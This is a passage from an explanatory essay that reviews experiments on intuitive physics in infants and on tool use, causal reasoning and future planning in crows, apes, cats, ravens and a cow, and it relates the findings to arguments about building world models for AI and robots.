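- **Continuity:** an object moves along an unbroken path, so it can't vanish in one place and reappear in another, or pass through something solid.
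- **Contact:** one inanimate object can change another's movement only by touching it.

The evidence for cohesion comes partly from how infants use movement to decide where one object ends and another begins. Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, showed four-month-olds an object whose middle was hidden. When the two visible ends moved together, the infants treated them as parts of a single object. *Gestalt relations and object perception* describes experiments with two touching objects that differed in colour, texture and shape. Infants of three to five months treated them as two objects only when they moved separately, whereas an adult would use the colours to tell them apart.

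*Spatiotemporal continuity, smoothness of motion and object identity in infancy* (Spelke, Kestenbaum and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment on continuity that used two narrow screens with a gap between them. Four-month-olds watched an object go behind one screen and an identical-looking object come out from behind the other. When nothing crossed the gap, an adult would conclude that there were two objects. The infants were then shown displays of one or two objects, and how long they looked at each suggested that they too used the continuity of the movement to work out how many there were.

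Infants apply only some of the principles to people. They accept that a person can start moving without being struck, but *Five month old infants know humans are solid like inanimate objects* (Saxe, 2005) found that they still expect people to be solid.

The principles are very general and leave infants a great deal to learn. In Baillargeon's version of the theory, infants start with a similar framework that also includes gravity, and then learn which features matter in each kind of event. For example, they must learn that an object's width determines whether it will fit into a container. The theory therefore implies that evolution supplied only part of intuitive physics.

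### Simpler explanations for longer looking

These conclusions depend on what it means when an infant looks longer, and critics have argued since the 1990s that it may have nothing to do with knowledge of objects. In the 1985 experiment, the screen's impossible full swing was also the familiar one, and infants sometimes prefer familiar things. In a 1982 experiment by Rose and colleagues, three-and-a-half-month-olds preferred a familiar shape after looking at it for 10 seconds but a new one after 30. The infants watching the screen might have looked longer at the full swing because they hadn't finished taking it in.

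Three results are evidence against the explanation that infants looked longer because they were still taking in the movement. Infants who saw the box beside the screen had the same habituation but no lasting preference for the full swing. If the explanation were right, the effect in Baillargeon's 1987 results should have been strongest in infants who failed to habituate, but those infants looked equally at both events. In the 1993 experiment with the unsupported box, infants looked longer at the impossible event without any earlier trials to make either event familiar.

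Bogartz and colleagues suggested a more elaborate explanation for the rabbit experiment, in which infants watched only the strip of screen at the height of the rabbit's face. With the tall rabbit, that strip included part of the new window, so it looked different from before. Margoni and colleagues reply that the infants would have had to overlook a window seven times the size of the rabbit's face whenever the short rabbit appeared. An earlier result is more persuasive. Infants who were first shown two tall rabbits, one on each side of the screen, did not look longer when no rabbit appeared in the window. The event was the same, but these infants had an explanation for it, since one rabbit could have stopped behind the screen while the other came out.

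Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, tested the critics' explanation on a larger scale. They combined 76 studies of 1,899 infants aged three to twelve months and calculated two effects in each study:

surprise effect = looking at the unexpected event − looking at the expected event

novelty effect = looking at the expected event − looking at the last habituation trial

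The expected event looks new but violates no expectation, so the novelty effect shows how much infants respond to a change in appearance alone. Infants looked about 1.7 seconds longer because of novelty and another 2.1 seconds because of surprise. The two effects did not rise and fall together, as they should if surprise were just more novelty. Infants who got bored quickly had a larger novelty effect but no larger surprise effect, while younger infants had a larger surprise effect but no larger novelty effect.

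This is good evidence that longer looking isn't only a response to appearances. But most of the 76 studies were about the actions of people and other agents rather than about objects, although Kunin and colleagues found no sign that the surprise effect differed between the two. The effect is also small, at 0.29 of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much results vary). If looking times followed a bell curve, a random look at an unexpected event would be longer than a random look at an expected one only about 58 per cent of the time. One of two checks suggested that journals had favoured positive results, and correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.17. The method can therefore show what a group of infants expects, but not much about any one infant.

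Other ways of measuring surprise give mixed results. In *Investigating looking and social looking measures as an index of infant violation*, Dunn and Bremner (2016) showed six-month-olds either an openly new object or one that the experimenters had secretly swapped. Looking time rose equally in both cases, but the infants looked at other people more after the secret swap, so they could apparently tell the two apart. *Pupillometric VoE paradigm reveals that 18- but not 10-month-olds spontaneously represent occluded objects* reports a less favourable result. A cover opened to reveal either an object or an empty space, and the researchers measured whether the infants' pupils widened. Each outcome was expected in some trials and unexpected in others, so differences in appearance could not explain the results. Only the eighteen-month-olds reacted to an object's unexpected disappearance.

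Defenders can reply that failing one task doesn't prove that infants lack the knowledge. Margoni and colleagues list many reasons why infants who have an expectation may not show it, including too few or too many practice trials, events that move too fast, and stress. They back up several of these with experiments in which infants succeeded once the researchers fixed the problem. Still, if successes count as evidence of knowledge and researchers can explain away any failure, the theory becomes very hard to refute. Researchers could avoid this by stating in advance which results would count against it and testing large numbers of infants in many laboratories. *ManyBabies 5* describes a study of this kind, designed to test at least 1,280 infants and find out when they prefer familiar things and when they prefer new ones.

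### Looking and acting

Infants' looking times also appear to show more knowledge of hidden objects than their searches do. According to *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, eight-month-olds look longer when someone retrieves an object from a place where it wasn't hidden. But nine-month-olds who have found a toy in one place often keep searching there after watching someone hide it elsewhere.

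Margoni and colleagues say most researchers now accept that young infants don't search for hidden toys because remembering a hidden object and organising a two-step action each take up much of their limited capacity, so they can do either one but not both together. In 1985, Baillargeon and colleagues favoured the explanation that young infants can't combine two actions. That turned out to be incomplete, because infants too young to search for a hidden toy can carry out a two-step action to get a toy they can see.

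Some critics think instead that knowledge comes in degrees. On this view, a young infant has a faint memory of the hidden object, strong enough to make an impossible event look odd but too weak to guide her hands. Five-month-olds have since reacted to impossible events involving an object they had last seen three or four minutes earlier, which suggests that the memory doesn't fade quickly. But a memory that lasts for minutes could still be too weak to act on, so this result doesn't rule out the critics' view.

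Whether infants' knowledge counts as understanding depends on what they can do with it. Margoni and colleagues distinguish between predicting an outcome and noticing afterwards that it doesn't fit. Looking time usually can't show which of these an infant has done. A world model of the kind LeCun wants has to predict the results of the system's own actions. Staring at the rotating screen's impossible swing is therefore evidence that infants have some intuitive physics before they have language, but not that they can use it to plan, for example by lifting the cloth. It supports only half of the premise that infants "plan and understand objects".

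### Chicks raised in unnatural worlds

The infant experiments also can't show whether the expectations are innate. Even a ten-week-old who has been awake for only eight hours a day has had about 560 hours to watch things move. Bremner, Slater and Johnson (2015), in *Perception of Object Persistence*, propose that object permanence develops out of perception and doesn't require innate knowledge. To settle the question, researchers would need to control everything an infant sees from birth. That would be unethical with human infants, but it can be done with chicks.

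Wood, Ullman, Spelke and colleagues hatched chicks in darkness and raised them in chambers whose walls displayed a virtual world (*Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, 2024). A chick becomes attached to the first moving object it sees and tries to stay near it, so it will search for the object without training. For the first four days, eight chicks saw a single object moving around an empty room, where nothing ever hid it from view.

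The researchers then tested whether the chicks would look for the object when it was hidden. In one task, the object moved behind one of two screens. In a harder task, a screen slid in front of the object and then moved back with the object still behind it. In the first minute of searching, all eight chicks spent more time near the correct screen in the first task, and seven did so in the second. They had never seen one object hide another, so they couldn't have learned from experience that hidden objects continue to exist.

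In a second experiment, four chicks grew up in an unnatural world that contradicted object permanence. An object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the other, without crossing the space between them. Four other chicks grew up in a normal world. The object's behaviour was equally predictable in both, and each chick saw it thousands of times. When the researchers then left the object hidden, all eight chicks searched near the screen it had gone behind, so the four from the unnatural world had apparently learned nothing from seeing it reappear elsewhere.

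A simpler rule, "go to where the object disappeared", would explain the second experiment without any idea of a lasting object. It doesn't explain the harder task in the first experiment, where the object disappeared in the middle of the room and the chicks went to the side. But a chick could pass that task by following whichever screen had covered the object. The groups were also very small, although each chick in the first experiment completed more than 700 trials.

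The chicks did need the right kind of experience. In earlier experiments, chicks raised with objects that visibly jumped from place to place were worse at finding hidden ones. Wood and colleagues suggest that chicks begin learning about objects before they hatch. Waves of activity sweep across an unhatched chick's retina, and each wave, much like an object, is a connected patch that moves along a continuous path. A brain that learns from these waves might come to expect continuous objects before it has seen any. If so, the expectation is both present at birth and learned, so the usual choice between "innate" and "learned" is too simple.

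The results show that an animal can start life expecting hidden objects to persist, but not that humans do, because human infants are far less mature at birth than chicks, which can walk and search within days of hatching. Species also differ in what they expect. In studies reviewed by Margoni and colleagues, rooks looked longer at three kinds of badly supported object that surprise human infants, but chimpanzees looked longer at only two of them. The exception was an object stuck to the side of a block with nothing underneath it.

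### Surprise as a guide to learning

A violated expectation may also help infants decide what to learn about. Stahl and Feigenson (2015), in *Observing the unexpected enhances infants’ learning and exploration*, showed 110 eleven-month-old infants either an event that violated an expectation about objects or a very similar one that did not. The infants learned new facts about an object more effectively, and explored it more, after it had violated an expectation.

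Infants also explored a surprising toy in ways that fitted what they had seen it do. They banged a toy car if they had watched it appear to pass through a wall, and picked it up and dropped it if they had watched it roll over a gap without falling, Smithsonian Magazine reported. General excitement doesn't easily explain this difference, though it might explain why infants played more with a surprising toy.

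Later work has extended the finding. Perez and Feigenson reported in 2021 that the infants who reacted most strongly at eleven months to an object passing through an obstacle also reacted most strongly at seventeen months to an object floating without support. Their reactions at seventeen months predicted how much their parents said they wanted explanations at age three. The Lab for Child Development's *Surprise-Induced Learning* lists a 2025 study which found that infants also learn better when their social expectations are violated. But these studies come from Feigenson's group, so successful replications by other laboratories would make the finding much more secure.

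### What engineers could borrow

The infant research gives engineers a useful list of abilities, but it doesn't show how to produce them in a machine. A household robot needs to expect that a cup still exists behind the cereal box and that a plate placed half over the edge of a table will fall. Infants have simple versions of these expectations before they can talk.

Researchers have also shown AI models possible and impossible events, with mixed results. The method is easy to apply to models, but the results are hard to interpret without good controls. A model may make larger errors on an impossible video simply because more of the picture changes, just as infants might have preferred the screen's larger swing. Tests of models therefore need a control like the box placed beside the screen, which made the same swing possible. Even a model that detects an impossible event may be unable to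 use the same knowledge to choose an action, as young infants apparently are.

A robot might also need less data if it practised most with the objects whose behaviour it had predicted wrongly. However, it would need a way to tell useful surprises from noise. If it sought out every prediction error, it could get stuck watching television static, which it could never learn to predict.

The weakest inference is that engineers must build in principles such as continuity by hand. The chick experiments support Zador's view that animals start life with much already in place, and count against the idea that a cat or a child learns all its physics by watching. But if waves in the retina prepare the chick's brain, engineers might achieve the same effect by first training a network on simple artificial scenes. In a comparison like the newborn embodied Turing test, a network would get the same four days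 of virtual life as the chicks. In the world where objects teleport, a flexible learner would probably come to expect them to. It would predict that world better than the chicks did, but would have to relearn how objects behave before it could be useful in a real kitchen.

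## Tool use and causal reasoning in crows, apes and cats

Young infants may notice that something impossible has happened to a hidden object and still be unable to go and find it. Adult animals can act on what they know, so researchers can give them practical problems, but a correct solution has more than one explanation. A dog that opens a gate by lifting the latch may understand that the latch holds the gate shut, or it may have learned only that lifting the latch leads to a run in the field. The latter would be associative learning, which links cues, actions and rewards without any model of why they go together.

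To find out whether an animal understands how a tool works or is only repeating a habit, researchers change the problem so that the habit no longer makes sense and see whether the animal changes what it does. The answer matters to the argument about AI because a world model has to predict the effects of actions in unfamiliar situations, which a habit can't do.

### Betty's hook

In 2002 a captive New Caledonian crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a plastic well. Wild New Caledonian crows make hooked tools from forked twigs, but nobody had reported them bending their tools. Betty seemed to have invented a solution to a problem she had never met, and she soon appeared in textbooks as an example of animal intelligence.

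*Tool bending in New Caledonian crows* (Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2016) offers a more ordinary explanation for Betty's wire bending. In the study, 18 wild-caught crows made 85 hooked tools from natural materials, and ten of the birds deliberately bent the shafts, although a hooked tool doesn't need a bent shaft. Most held the stick underfoot and pulled with the bill. One wedged it upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, just as Betty had done with her wire. Researchers caught Betty in the wild as a young bird, so she may have been doing to wire what crows do to twigs. Wire keeps a bend better than a twig, which would explain why the result looked so impressive.

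Rutz and colleagues leave open the possibility that Betty understood something about what she was doing. Over many later trials she found ways to bend strips of aluminium, and to straighten ones that were already bent. The researchers suggest that the original experiment needed a second task that she could solve with straight wire. If she had bent the wire there too, habit would have been the likely cause.

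Eight more captive crows later took bending tests. A student described the results in a master's thesis, and Rutz and colleagues found no convincing evidence of insight in those results. By 2016, when the striking result from one earlier crow had been famous for over a decade, no peer-reviewed journal had published the experiments with the other eight.

Rooks provide better evidence of invention, because captive rooks have bent wire into hooks and nobody has seen wild rooks use tools to find food. Orangutans can also bend hooks, according to *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)*. But *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?* reports that children fail up to the age of five, and that most succeed only at eight. A five-year-old surely knows more about how objects behave than a rook does, so bending a hook is a poor measure of physical understanding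 in general.

### Stones in water

In one of Aesop's fables, a thirsty crow drops stones into a pitcher until the water is high enough to drink. *Using the Aesop's Fable Paradigm to Investigate Causal Understanding of Water Displacement* (Jelbert, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) tested six wild-caught New Caledonian crows on a version of this problem, with a cube of meat floating out of reach in a tube. The researchers had already trained the crows to drop stones down a tube to collapse a platform and release food, so the birds didn't have to invent the solution. The experiment tested whether they would choose the tubes and objects that raise the water.

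The hardest task was the U-tube. The meat floated in a middle tube too narrow for stones, with a wider tube on each side. One of the wide tubes was connected to the middle one under the base, so stones dropped into it raised the meat. The crows couldn't see the connection, but coloured markers showed which tube was connected.

A few months later, *Modifications to the Aesop's Fable Paradigm Change New Caledonian Crow Performances* (Logan, Jelbert and colleagues, 2014) repeated the tasks with other crows and several improvements. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, which would be about 50 per cent from guessing. Each figure comes from only four to six birds, with 20 trials per bird.

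| Correct choice | Jelbert and colleagues | Logan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Water, not sand | 76% | 74% |
| Sinking objects, not floating ones | 88% | 85% |
| Solid objects, not hollow ones | 89% | 95% |
| Narrow tube, not wide, with equal water levels | 39% | 64% |
| Wide tube with high water, not narrow tube with low water | 87% | 79% |
| Connected tube, with the connection hidden | 49% | 47% |
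| Connected tube, with the connection visible | not tested | 44% |

The 39 per cent figure understates the crows' ability. They could get the meat from either tube, but the wide one took about seven blocks and the narrow one only two, so a crow that started with the wide tube made many more "wrong" choices. Their first choices were split almost evenly between the tubes. When Logan and colleagues supplied only four objects, enough to succeed only in the narrow tube, four of six crows learned to prefer it. Three of those then switched to the wide tube when only that one worked. They may have imagined how far the water would rise or noticed which tube brought the meat closer.

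The crows' high scores for choosing objects may partly reflect a preference for certain materials and shapes. Logan and colleagues also offered solid and hollow objects of equal weight for use on the collapsing platform, where both worked equally well. The crows, including some that had never done the water task, chose solid ones 95 per cent of the time. They apparently prefer solid objects, perhaps because these resemble the stones they trained with. Heavy rubber also feels more like stone than polystyrene does, so the same bias could explain some of their success with sinking objects. *Performance in Object-Choice Aesop's Fable Tasks Are Influenced by Object Biases* found that such preferences affect crows' choices but not children's.

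In the experiment by Jelbert and colleagues, the crows quickly learned from their mistakes in the task with unequal water levels. On the first trial, every crow dropped at least three blocks into the tube that could never work, but all of them reliably avoided it within 11 trials. A bird that understood the problem could have chosen correctly from the start.

### When failure counts as evidence

The crows' failure on the U-tube task is interesting because a purely associative learner should pass it. It only has to learn that stones dropped beside the red triangle bring food. Most eight-year-olds solve the task this way, and some also guess that there is a hidden pipe. Jelbert and colleagues suggest that the crows failed because they had some idea of how water should behave, and a stone that raises the water in a different tube contradicts it. Eurasian jays failed the same task after passing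 more natural ones.

*Investigating animal cognition with the Aesop's Fable paradigm* (Jelbert, Taylor and Gray, 2015) concludes that New Caledonian crows and jays learn more easily when a cue has a causal connection to the result. The crows learned to favour large stones and water-filled tubes when these raised the food, but couldn't use the same things as signs of where food was hidden. Jays that could learn which materials raise water didn't learn to choose between red and blue wood chips when only the colour mattered.

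But an animal can fail for many reasons. The crows had to drop stones in one place while watching the meat in another, and the tubes were unusually close together. When Logan and colleagues moved the tubes apart, one of the five crows, Kitty, passed. They then removed the coloured markers and exposed the pipe. All five crows failed, and they rarely bent down to look at the pipe. Kitty had probably passed the earlier test by learning which colour to choose.

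Even her success might be luck. A bird that guesses on 20 trials has about a 2 per cent chance of getting 15 or more right. With five guessing birds, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10 per cent.

Logan and colleagues corrected for this problem, and Kitty's result barely passed the usual statistical threshold. Small samples can also miss an ability. If half of all crows could solve the U-tube, four crows chosen at random would all fail about one time in 16.

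*'Aesop's fable' experiments demonstrate trial-and-error learning in birds, but no causal understanding* (Ghirlanda and Lind, 2017) argues that the birds begin with useful preferences and learn the rest by trial and error. Learning one task also didn't help a bird with the next, though it should have if the bird recognised all the tasks as ways of raising water. This account fits most of the results in the table well, but it doesn't easily explain why the birds learn some rules so much faster than others, unless evolution has prepared them to notice links that are usually causal. Such preparation would be built-in knowledge about the physical world, of the kind Zador attributes to animals, but much less than an understanding of displacement.

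Results also vary between species. *Western scrub-jays do not appear to attend to functionality* reports a failure on the same type of task, so journals haven't published only successes, although nobody knows how many failures went unreported.

### Apes and hidden causes

Before the water tasks, the standard test of causal understanding was the trap-tube. Food lies inside a clear horizontal tube with a hole in the floor, and the animal must use a stick to get the food out without losing it down the hole. Jelbert and colleagues cite experiments in which two of five chimpanzees learned to do this within 140 trials. Three of six New Caledonian crows and seven of eight rooks learned it within 150. These results would rank rooks above chimpanzees in causal understanding, which is a reason to doubt that the trap-tube is a good test of it.

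Daniel Povinelli, a psychologist who has spent much of his career testing chimpanzees, takes such results as evidence that apes reason only about what they can see. In his view, a chimpanzee can learn that food disappears when it reaches a hole but has no concept of an unseen force, such as gravity, that pulls it down. He bases his argument partly on a follow-up test.

1. An animal learns to keep the food away from the hole.
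2. The experimenter turns the tube over, so that the trap is in the ceiling and can't catch anything.
3. An animal that knows why the trap was dangerous should now ignore it. One that has only learned to avoid holes should go on avoiding it.

Animals have kept avoiding the trap even when it is harmless, but so have human adults, who certainly know that things fall. There is no penalty for avoiding it, so a person or an ape that understands the trap may still take the longer way round. The test therefore can't show that apes lack the concept. Apes also did much better when they could pull the food instead of pushing it, and every animal passed a version that needed no tool, so at least some of the original failures must have come from the difficulty of using a stick.

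Povinelli's view is still a useful challenge, because anyone who claims that apes understand causes has to find behaviour that visible features can't explain. Orangutans may have shown such behaviour. *Comparing the Performances of Apes (Gorilla gorilla, Pan troglodytes, Pongo pygmaeus)* describes an experiment in which Mendes, Hanus and Call gave five orangutans a tube with a peanut floating out of reach in a little water at the bottom. The orangutans collected water in their mouths and spat it into the tube until they could take the peanut. They didn't spit into an empty tube when the peanut lay out of reach in front of it, so spitting wasn't just their response to any food they couldn't get.

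*Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks* reports that only a small proportion of four-year-olds think of adding water, while up to 75 per cent of eight-year-olds do.

The orangutans could see the peanut rise, so one might have spat once for some other reason, seen the peanut move closer, and carried on. *Raising the level* tested this explanation with an opaque tube whose only opening was a hole near the top. The animals couldn't see the peanut until it reached the hole, and they had to fetch each mouthful of water from a tap about a metre and a half away. Only two orangutans took part, because a third showed no interest, but both solved the problem. They had used taps for years, so they may have learned elsewhere that containers fill up. Still, they kept going through several steps that brought no visible progress, which is hard to explain as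 a habit strengthened by each small success.

### Cats

LeCun's argument relies on the claim that a house cat understands the physical world and plans complex actions. The experimental evidence for this is weak.

In 2009 researchers tested whether 15 cats understood that pulling a string brings the food tied to its end. With a single string, every cat got the food. With two parallel strings, only one of which had food on it, no cat consistently chose the right one. With two crossed strings, one cat consistently chose the wrong string and the others did no better than chance.

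The cats may have failed because they weren't trying to choose, rather than because they didn't understand the connection. With parallel strings, a cat could have succeeded just by pulling the string nearest the food, without understanding why that works, but the cats didn't do even that. *What's going on in your cat's head*, in Scientific American, similarly suggests that cats may simply love pulling string. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that cats understand strings, and only weak evidence that they don't.

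A more favourable experiment used the violation-of-expectation method. In *There's no ball without noise* (2016), Saho Takagi and colleagues shook a box in front of a cat and then turned it over. An electromagnet inside the box could hold metal balls still, so the researchers controlled both whether the box rattled and whether a ball fell out. As Why Evolution Is True's *Do cats understand the laws of physics?* (2016) explains, each of 30 cats saw all four combinations:

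| | A ball falls out | Nothing falls out |
|---|---|---|
| **The box rattled** | Expected | Surprising |
| **The box was silent** | Surprising | Expected |

Overall, the cats looked longer after the surprising combinations. Takagi and colleagues concluded that cats use a "causal-logical understanding" of sounds to predict objects they can't see.

The most important comparison doesn't support this conclusion. A cat that expects a ball after hearing a rattle should look longer when nothing falls out than when a ball does, but the cats looked for about the same time in both cases. They looked longer at an empty box that had rattled than at one that had been silent, but a rattling box may simply be more interesting. The best evidence that they expected a ball only after a rattle is that they looked longer when a ball fell from a silent box than from one that had rattled. Even this could be because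 the ball was the first interesting thing to happen, whereas after a rattle some of the novelty had worn off.

A falling ball may also fascinate cats so much that it hides their surprise at an empty box. But even on a generous reading, the cats had learned only that noises come from things, which is useful for hunting mice. A cat could learn this by association.

These experiments do not support the claims that cats understand physical causes and plan complex actions. They do not refute the claims either, because cats are uncooperative subjects and may do better in tests that resemble hunting. Cats control their bodies far better than robots do, so LeCun's comparison is fair for movement, but it is much weaker as evidence that cats have the kind of world model he wants to build.

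### A cow with a brush

The evidence depends heavily on which animals people happen to study, as a recent case shows. Veronika, a 13-year-old pet cow in Austria, scratches herself with sticks, a habit her owner first noticed more than ten years ago. Two biologists in Vienna saw a video of her and tested her with a stiff-bristled deck brush. They laid it on the ground with the bristles pointing left or right at random, and recorded which end she used and on which part of her body, according to Vetmeduni's *Flexible use of a multi-purpose tool by a cow*. She preferred the bristles for her back and other firm areas, which she scratched with sweeping strokes, and used the smooth end of the handle more gently on her udder and belly.

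The broom was placed randomly, so Veronika wasn't just taking the nearer end. Her preferences were also unlikely to be chance, given the 70 trials reported in Smithsonian magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom*. Using two parts of one tool for different purposes is very rare, and the biologists say that only chimpanzees had previously provided solid evidence of it.

Veronika the cow had years of practice and could feel at once whether she had chosen well, so she could have learned by trial and error that bristles feel good on her back and bad on her udder. SciTechDaily's *This Cow Uses Tools* quotes one of the researchers as saying that using a tool on one's own body is generally considered less complex than using it on something else. Veronika's tool use is evidence of flexible behaviour, but not evidence that she understands why bristles scratch.

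The biologists noticed the cow because she was exceptional, so her case is weak evidence of how common the ability is. Antonio Osuna-Mascaró, who tested her, told Scientific American that he doubts she is "the Einstein of cows" (*A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence*). He thinks other cattle might do the same if they lived as long and had as many things to play with.

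### Chimpanzees that change their minds

The results that are hardest to explain by association come from recent work on how chimpanzees respond when the evidence changes. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) hid food in one of two boxes. The chimpanzee received a clue, chose a box, received a second clue pointing to the other box, and could then choose again. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* reports that in one experiment the weak evidence was the rattle of a shaken box and the strong evidence was a view inside through a glass pane.

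A rational chooser combines clues by multiplying the odds. Suppose that a rattle makes food three times as likely to be in box A as in box B, while a look through the glass makes it twenty times as likely to be in B. The odds for A against B are then 3 to 20, so the chance that the food is in B is 20/23, about 87 per cent. An animal that heard the rattle first should switch to B, and one that looked first should stay with B.

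*Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026) reports that, in the first two of four experiments, 15 chimpanzees were much more likely to switch boxes when their original evidence was weaker than the new evidence. Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees consciously weigh pieces of evidence against each other, or at least represent them as evidence. But the results of these two experiments can be explained without assuming either. A chimpanzee would make the same choices if each clue simply attracted it towards a box and the sight of food attracted it more than a rattle did.

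A third experiment, with 22 chimpanzees, is harder to explain in this way. A chimpanzee chose a box because it had rattled, and the experimenter then revealed that the box contained either a stone or a leaf. A stone could have made the noise, so the rattle was no longer a reason to expect food, but a leaf could not, so the box had to contain something else. In a visual version, the chimpanzee chose a box after seeing food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a clear screen or one with a picture of an apple stuck to it. The chimpanzees switched to the other box more often after the stone and the picture than after the leaf and the clear screen, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The researchers had registered their plans before they started, so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

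A learned link between rattles and food doesn't predict this, because neither a stone nor a leaf is food, and seeing either one gives no information about the other box. The chimpanzees seem to have worked out that the stone explained the noise. That would mean reasoning about a cause they had not seen in action, which is very close to what Povinelli thinks they can't do.

No simple associative account yet explains why a chimpanzee gives up a box when it discovers that its reason for choosing the box was bad. Association could explain the result with the stone if chimpanzees have often heard stones rattle and seeing one makes the sound less attractive. The picture of the apple would need a separate explanation, because it looks like food and should attract the animal if it has any effect at all. Researchers could test the associative account with objects whose sounds the chimpanzees had learned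 only the day before, including some that look noisy but are silent.

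## Planning for the future in ravens and great apes

The chimpanzees that switched boxes were choosing food they could have straight away. The first premise of the argument about AI also includes the claim that animals plan for the future. Much behaviour that prepares an animal for the future needs no plan. Birds migrate and build nests by instinct, and a learned habit can turn out to be useful later by chance. Under a strict definition, an animal plans when it acts now to meet a need it doesn't yet have, and neither instinct nor past reward dictates the action.

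### Conditions for a fair test

The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler suggested the basic experiment for testing whether apes can plan in 1922 but never ran it, as Kabadayi (2017) recounts in *Planning and inhibition in corvids*. Köhler's chimpanzees stacked boxes to reach a hanging banana, but they could always see the boxes and the banana together. He proposed shutting a hungry ape in a room full of boxes and later letting it into a second room, which had a banana on the ceiling but no boxes. After a few rounds, an ape that could plan should bring a box with it.

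The memory researcher Endel Tulving proposed a "spoon test", named after an Estonian children's story. A girl dreams of a party where only guests with their own spoon may eat the chocolate pudding, so the next night she takes a spoon to bed. In 2010 the psychologists Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis set four conditions for a convincing spoon test.

| Condition | What it is meant to exclude |
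|---|---|
| Only the first attempt counts | The animal learns the answer during the test |
| The problem is new | Instinct or earlier rewards supply the answer |
| The choice and its payoff are far apart in time and place | The animal reacts to what it can see |
| The animal succeeds at more than one kind of task | It has a specialised instinct, such as hoarding food |

Some researchers add a test of self-control by putting a small treat beside the tool. The animal has to give up the treat to get something better later.

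Showing that an animal is planning for a future need is harder, because an ape that saves a tool may already want the food. Experiments with jays, which hide food, come closer. Scrub-jays stored more food in a room where they had repeatedly gone without breakfast than in one where they had been fed. But jays hoard by nature, so this ability might not extend to anything else. Canada jays did not show the same result, according to the review *Dimensions of corvid consciousness*.

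### Apes that saved their tools

In *Apes save tools for future use* (2006), Mulcahy and Call tested bonobos and orangutans, five of each according to Scientific American.

1. An ape learned to get food by pushing a tube into an apparatus.
2. The experimenters blocked the apparatus and offered the ape the tube along with three useless objects.
3. The ape went to a waiting room with whatever it had taken, and the experimenters cleared away the rest.
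4. An hour later the ape could return. If it had brought the tube back, it could use it to get the food.

The apes saved the right tool more often than the baseline rate, even when the wait was 14 hours. In a third experiment, the apes needed a hook, and they succeeded even though they couldn't see the apparatus when they chose. Science News reported in *Mental Leap* that one orangutan came back with the wrong tool and reshaped it until it worked.

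Mulcahy and Call also tested whether the apes carried the tool only because they had been rewarded for carrying it. Four new apes could get food by bringing back the hook, but had no task to use it on. Two never brought it, and the other two did so in only 2 of 16 trials. If reward alone explained the earlier results, these apes should have learned to carry the hook too. But they had to wait longer than the earlier apes between picking up the hook and getting the food, which makes it harder to learn that one leads to the other.

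### Ravens with stones and bottle caps

*Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering* (Kabadayi and Osvath, 2017) describes similar tests of five hand-raised ravens, with four birds in each task. In one task, a raven dropped a stone into a box to release food. In the other, it gave a person a bottle-cap token in exchange for food. Ravens rarely use tools in the wild and nobody has seen them barter there, so instinct is unlikely to explain success in these tasks.

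The ravens first learned what the stone and the token were for, and that certain other objects were useless. Later, in a different place, they chose from a tray that held the useful object and three of the useless ones. The box or the bartering person appeared after a delay.

| Test | Stone | Token |
|---|---|---|
| 15-minute delay | Chosen and used in 79% of trials | 143 of 144 choices correct; 78% of chosen tokens exchanged |
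| 17-hour delay | Chosen and used in 89% of trials | Chosen and exchanged in 96% of trials |
| Small treat on the tray, 15-minute delay | Chosen in 74% of trials | Chosen in 73% of trials |
| Small treat on the tray, no delay | Chosen in 100% of trials | Chosen in 100% of trials |

The first figure would have been 86 per cent if one raven had not worked out how to open the box without a stone.

Kabadayi and Osvath give two reasons to think the birds were planning. First, every raven chose the useful object on its first trial in each task, before it could have learned anything from the test. Second, the ravens passed up the small treat more often when the better food was available sooner. If they had simply liked the stone and the token, the delay shouldn't have mattered.

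Kabadayi and Osvath conclude that ravens use tools in these tests at least as well as apes, barter better than apes, and outperform four-year-old children in a comparable test. But the ravens and apes were trained differently, so their scores can't be used to rank their ability to plan. The ravens had 35 practice exchanges with the token and a session with the useless objects, whereas Mulcahy and Call's apes had less practice and no such session.

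### The objection from past reward

Critics, including the psychologists Redshaw, Taylor and Suddendorf, argue that the animals may have chosen the useful object because it was the one they valued most. The ravens had earned food with the stone and the token but never with the other objects, so they could have chosen correctly without thinking about the future. Their success on the first trial doesn't rule this out, because they had already been trained. Hampton (2019), in *Parallel overinterpretation of behavior of apes and corvids*, says that the experiments do not demonstrate planning.

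Osvath had acknowledged the same difficulty in earlier work with apes. *Great apes can defer exchange*, a 2013 study he co-wrote, found that chimpanzees and orangutans could save a token and trade it later. It warned that the apes might have picked the token only because it had so often brought them food.

An experiment with children supports the critics, as Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues (2020) explain in *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use*. Children saw a problem and later chose between two objects they had reason to value, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, although they could remember the problem. A child who can't plan for a particular problem might therefore still pass an ordinary spoon test, where only one of the objects has any value, and so might a raven.

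### How value passes from food to a stone

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, tested this objection with a computer simulation. His simulated animals learn by *conditioned reinforcement*, in which something that regularly leads to a reward becomes rewarding itself. Animal trainers use this when they sound a clicker before giving food, and the animal soon works just to hear the click.

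The simulated animal stores a value for each thing it encounters and for each action it can take. After every step it updates them by the rule

new value = old value + 0.2 × (value of what came next − old value).

Lind sets the value of the good food at 6 and the small treat at 2. This example starts all other values at 0 and omits the small penalty he assigns to each action. In training, the raven takes the stone, sees the box, uses the stone and gets the food.

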